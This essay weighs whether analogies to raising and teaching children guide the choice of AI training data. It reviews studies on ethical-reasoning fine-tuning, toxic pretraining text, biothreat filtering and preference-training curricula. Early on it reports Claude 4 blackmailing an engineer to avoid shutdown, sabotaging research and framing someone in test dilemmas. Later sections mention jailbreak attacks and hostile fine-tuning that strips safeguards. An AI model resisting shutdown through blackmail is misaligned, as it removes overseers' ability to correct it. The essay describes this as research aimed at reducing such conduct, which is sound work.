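Yudkowsky's objection to raising an AI like a child applies to all three analogies. In 2008 he called this mistake the "detached lever fallacy", after a television story in which a captain takes a lever from a captured alien ship to his own and can then fly through asteroids as the aliens did. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it. Kindness and discipline work on children, he argued, because evolution built brains that respond to them. Even in children, the result can differ from the input. Children who grow up hearing a mixture of makeshift languages with little grammar end up speaking a language with a full grammar.

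An obvious reply to Yudkowsky is that training data do shape a language model's character. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, stories about well-behaved AI made a pretrained model choose misaligned actions much less often. Yudkowsky wrote before such models existed, and they do have machinery that responds to their upbringing, because training makes them imitate text.

That reply shows that the input matters, but not that we can use experience with children to choose it. If Yudkowsky's argument is right, a parent's advice will work only where training happens to have a mechanism that does the same job as the one in children. If models learned only by imitation, examples of good behavior should be enough to produce it, and bad text should always produce a worse model. Neither of these two predictions has held up well.

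### Explaining reasons

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested the first analogy after finding that Claude 4 sometimes behaved badly in invented dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe the company's attempt to fix this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

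The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant always resisted the temptation, but this barely helped. They then generated new answers by also instructing the model to think carefully about its role, be open and respect human decisions, and removed these instructions before training. The assistant still resisted in every example, but it more often discussed its ethical reasons.

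| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior with ethical reasoning | About 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, but more of it | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last row is the most surprising. In those examples a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so they look much less like the test. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test. The resulting model also did best on a broader check for misaligned behavior, so it is less likely to have merely learned to recognise the test.

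The quality of the advice mattered a lot. To write it, a model drafted each answer, compared it with Anthropic's constitution (its written account of how Claude should behave), and rewrote the draft to fit. Without the rewriting step, the rate of unethical choices was 19%, barely better than with no fine-tuning.

These comparisons are good evidence that examples of the right action are not enough. The assistant declined in both sets of dilemmas, and Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they cut the datasets to 8,000 conversations each. But the comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasons. The extra instructions also asked for openness and deference, so the new answers may show better conduct as well as better explanations. Training on such answers without the instructions could teach the model to act as if the instructions were always present. A stricter control would keep the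 actions from the best dataset and delete the explanations, or replace them with equally long text about something else.

According to the appendix, the rate fell further when the training examples put an instruction to be ruthless before the good answers. This may make the good behavior more robust because the model has to produce it despite the instruction, but few parents would teach honesty by first telling a child to be ruthless.

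A plausible explanation for the main result is that an example without reasons fits too many characters. An assistant that doesn't blackmail anyone might object to blackmail, or might not have noticed the chance. Kutasov and colleagues saw that the first set of answers often ignored the unethical option. An answer that gives reasons rules out more of these characters, so the model has more information about how to act in a new situation. Parents give reasons for a similar purpose, since a child who knows why lying is wrong can apply the point to a lie nobody has warned them about. But this explanation doesn't require the model to be persuaded by the reasons, as a child might be.

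Kutasov and colleagues talk about teaching and principles, but they reached their method by trying many datasets rather than by applying research on children. They borrowed more directly from human psychology when they wrote roughly 12,000 stories in which characters set healthy boundaries, manage self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to other documents reduced misaligned behavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. They aren't sure the psychological content was responsible, and think any stories about kind, ethical AI might work equally well.

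### Should the explanation come first?

A teacher might explain a principle before showing examples, so that pupils know what to look for. Anthropic used that order in its experiments, training a base model first on documents about the constitution and stories about AI, then on ordinary conversations. A model trained on a large set of these documents had a blackmail rate of 19%, compared with 65% for a model trained without them. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the advantage remained after reinforcement learning.

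This shows that adding the explanation helped, but not that the explanation had to come first, because the comparison model never saw the documents. Kutasov and colleagues chose this order partly because they expected a base model, which has learned most of its facts from documents, to absorb new facts about Claude from documents too. When they rewrote the same material as questions and answers, the model recalled it less well and made up more. That comparison concerns format, and the teaching analogy makes no prediction about format.

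To test whether the order matters, researchers could train one model on the documents and then on examples of good conduct, a second in the reverse order, and a third on the two mixed together. All three would finish on the same ordinary conversations, so that none had an advantage from recency. If explanations prepare a model to interpret examples, the first model should do best in unfamiliar dilemmas. If explanations only supply information, the order should make little difference.

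### Shielding the model from bad text

Developers commonly filter toxic text out of pretraining data, much as parents keep some material from children. Developers have a simpler reason than parents do, because a model trained to imitate text will imitate toxic text too. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned whether filtering is still wise when a developer plans to train or adjust the model afterwards.

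Their argument comes from geometry. A network represents a concept roughly as a direction in the space of its internal activity, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They measured the overlap of concept i as

overlap = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

where v_i is a direction of length 1. A value near 0 means that changing one concept leaves the others alone, and a value near 1 means that it disturbs at least one of them. In a tiny network with four dimensions and 12 concepts, a concept that was rare in the training data overlapped more with the rest, and the overlap fell as it became more common. Li and colleagues reasoned that a model that has seen little toxic text will have a blurred idea of toxicity, which is hard to remove without damaging something else.

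They tested this on models with a billion weights. Every model trained on the same amount of clean web text, about 20 billion tokens. Some also trained on posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, and these posts made up as much as 25% of their training data. They trained two models for each mixture. The table compares the toxicity of output, on a scale from 0 to 100, between models trained only on clean text and models trained on a mixture containing 10% 4chan posts. Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it generates text.

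| What the developer did after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Asked the model to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan posts was more toxic at first, as imitation predicts, but less toxic after each correction. Weak steering did little harm to its general ability to predict text, but strong steering, which produced the 2.6, did considerably more. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan posts and rose beyond that.

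A second test gives weaker support. With strong steering, automatically optimised attacks got harmful answers from the clean model 46% of the time and from the 4chan model 38.5% of the time. Each figure comes from 200 prompts, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, so having less clean text can't explain why the 4chan model did better. But they didn't train a comparison model with an equal amount of added harmless forum posts, so some of the benefit might come from extra text or from more varied, informal language. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity did identify toxic text more accurately in the model trained with the most 4chan posts, which suggests that toxicity itself contributed.

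The researchers didn't design the experiment around upbringing, though its result may remind readers of a sheltered child who can't recognise bad company. The result fits the poor early safety scores of the model that Sam and colleagues trained only on safe text.

### When filtering works

The strongest case for filtering concerns dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to protect models whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Existing safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred updates of hostile fine-tuning, so they tried to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data.

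They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. A program first searched each document for terms linked to biological threats. The stricter version of the filter removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a more selective version, a small language model then read the flagged documents from the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Even with this second step, the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

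The filtered models did poorly on questions about biological threats but kept their general abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 updates of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text on the subject, more than ten times what earlier safeguards withstood. The unfiltered model had the same design and trained on the same number of tokens, so the missing documents most likely explain the difference. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

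O'Brien and colleagues and Li and colleagues have different goals, so their results don't conflict. Dangerous biology depends on many specific facts that a model can't easily infer, so a model that never sees them lacks that knowledge. Toxic conduct needs very little special knowledge. The model trained only on clean text still produced plenty of toxic output, and it needed a clear representation of toxicity to avoid doing so. A developer can therefore remove from the training data laboratory methods for making a virus more infectious, but keep examples of abuse.

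Who controls the finished model also matters, because steering works only while someone applies it. A user who downloads the weights can leave out the steering, and would then have a more toxic model than if the developer had filtered the training text.

The shielding analogy gives poor guidance here because it treats both goals as protection from bad influence. It would lead a developer to the right choice for dangerous knowledge, though for a different reason, and possibly to the wrong choice for toxicity. Imitation alone would mislead a developer in the same way, because it predicts how toxic the untreated model is but not how easily later training can change that.

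### Difficult pairs in preference training

Designers have relied more openly on the classroom when choosing data for preference training. The usual method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For each pair of answers it computes a margin

m = log(π(better) / π_ref(better)) − log(π(worse) / π_ref(worse))

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer and π_ref is the probability from the reference model, normally a copy made before this stage. The loss is −log σ(βm), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant. Each pair's update is then proportional to σ(−βm).

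At the start, m is 0 for every pair, so each has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 if βm rises to 2 because the model has learned the preference, and rises to 0.88 if βm drops to −2. DPO therefore puts the most weight on the pairs the model gets most wrong, unlike reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that the hardest pairs do harm because they exceed the model's capacity. To find these pairs, they split the data in half, trained a model on one half and measured its loss on the other, then repeated this with three different splits. They counted pairs with a high loss as difficult. Different models, trained on different samples, learned to judge the same test pairs in much the same order.

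They then compared three ways of training four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The first used all the pairs in random order, the second used all the pairs from easy to hard, and the third used only the easiest 50% or 60%, shuffled. In the sorted runs, performance declined once training reached the hard pairs. The shuffled easy pairs did about as well as the easy part of the sorted run, so the gain came mainly from leaving out the harder pairs rather than from the order.

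The best share of the data to use rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion weights to 81% for one with 14 billion. A teacher would expect this, since abler pupils can handle harder work. Gao and colleagues also tried to rule out other causes. Changing the learning rate didn't help, nor did mixing random pairs into the sorted order. Reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help either, which they take as evidence against labelling errors. That test is weak, because if most of those labels were right, reversing them all would create more errors than it fixed.

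Labelling errors are common in this kind of data. Before their experiment on safety training, Kumar and colleagues checked two popular datasets. In one, 82% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because the label meant only that the other answer was worse. In the other, 87% of the rejected answers were safe. Such pairs appear difficult for any model that has learned to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones.

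### Too hard for the model, or for the method?

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hard pairs are useless or whether DPO uses them badly. A pair counted as hard when its two answers had nearly equal quality scores. When two answers are almost the same, DPO can lower the probability of both, including the preferred one.

They trained a model with DPO on pairs sorted from easy to hard, then compared three ways of handling the hardest 7,387 pairs: continuing with DPO, dropping them, or training the model to imitate the better answer, as in supervised fine-tuning. All three versions shared the same earlier training, so they differed only in how they handled the hard pairs. Imitation gave the best length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which another model judges the answers. The full method scored 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for ordinary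 DPO.

If the pairs were too hard for the model, they should not have helped under any method. The capacity explanation could still hold if learning what a good answer looks like, by imitation, is easier than learning why it is slightly better than another. Either way, discarding the pairs as too advanced would have wasted useful training data. The gain wasn't general, though. On Arena-Hard, a test with harder questions, the new method scored 16.6% and ordinary DPO scored 20.4%.

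Leaving out difficult pairs also worked much less well in these experiments than in the original ones. With one instruction-tuned model, Pang and colleagues report a score of 3.3% for Gao and colleagues' selective method and 19.5% for ordinary DPO. Unsuitable settings may explain so low a score, but it suggests that leaving out difficult pairs is not safe in every case.

### A curriculum with a random control

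The best evidence that order itself can help in preference training comes from Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*. They ranked pairs of answers by how close the two were in quality and by how complex the prompt was. To measure complexity, they had a model answer each prompt 10 times and calculated how much the answers varied in predictability. Combining the two rankings gave a grid of nine groups, which they used as training stages.

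The control used the same stages but assigned pairs to them at random. The table gives results for a model with 8 billion weights, averaged over five seeds.

| Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, shuffled | 35.2 | 28.6 |
| Stages filled at random | 34.5 | 27.8 |
| Simple prompts first | 35.9 | 29.3 |
| Clear preferences first | 38.5 | 32.1 |
| Both together | 41.2 | 35.1 |
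| Both, with the next stage chosen during training | 41.8 | 35.6 |

Random stages did slightly worse than no stages, so dividing training into stages doesn't explain the gain. A six-point difference is also large compared with the spread of about one point between seeds. In the last row, a program picked the next group by how much the model's loss on it had been falling, and its choices closely followed the planned easy-to-hard order. The main comparison has no hard-to-easy run, so it can't show whether direction mattered or whether grouping similar pairs was enough.

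Li, Geng and colleagues justify the curriculum by gradient noise, not by human learning. They argue that complex prompts and answers of similar quality both make the updates less consistent, so a curriculum should control both. Their measurements support the claim about prompts. But their table, as labelled, shows more noise when the preference is clear, which contradicts the claim about answers unless the labels refer to rank in difficulty.

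This positive result is hard to reconcile with the finding that sorting adds little once the hardest pairs are gone. The reference model may explain some of the difference. Li, Geng and colleagues replaced it with the current model whenever the two drifted too far apart, which resets m to 0 and gives every pair a weight of 0.5 again. Kumar and colleagues also updated it between stages, and the model's preference for safe answers jumped each time. But the random stages had the same updates and gained nothing, so the updates can only have helped in combination with the order.

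Other work suggests that both order and content matter. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) describes a method that trains on other users' preferences first in order to satisfy users whose preferences are hard to train for. Putting the same stages in random order gave worse results in every case. Removing the method's restriction to users within a certain reach lowered average satisfaction from 0.365 to 0.208, which is consistent with Vygotsky's theory. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) held the number of pairs constant and found that better-chosen pairs improved several curriculum methods, which is an effect of content.

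The capacity explanation fits the results on model size less well. If large models can handle harder pairs, they should need a curriculum less. But in one series of runs by Kumar and colleagues, with a single seed at each size, the curriculum helped larger models more: it reduced harmful responses by 1.6 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion weights, 13 points at 4 billion and 29 points at 8 billion. They measured difficulty differently from Gao and colleagues, so their hard pairs may not be the ones that Gao and colleagues would remove. Scoring one dataset by every measure and training models of several sizes on each ranking would show whether "too difficult" means the same thing in both experiments.
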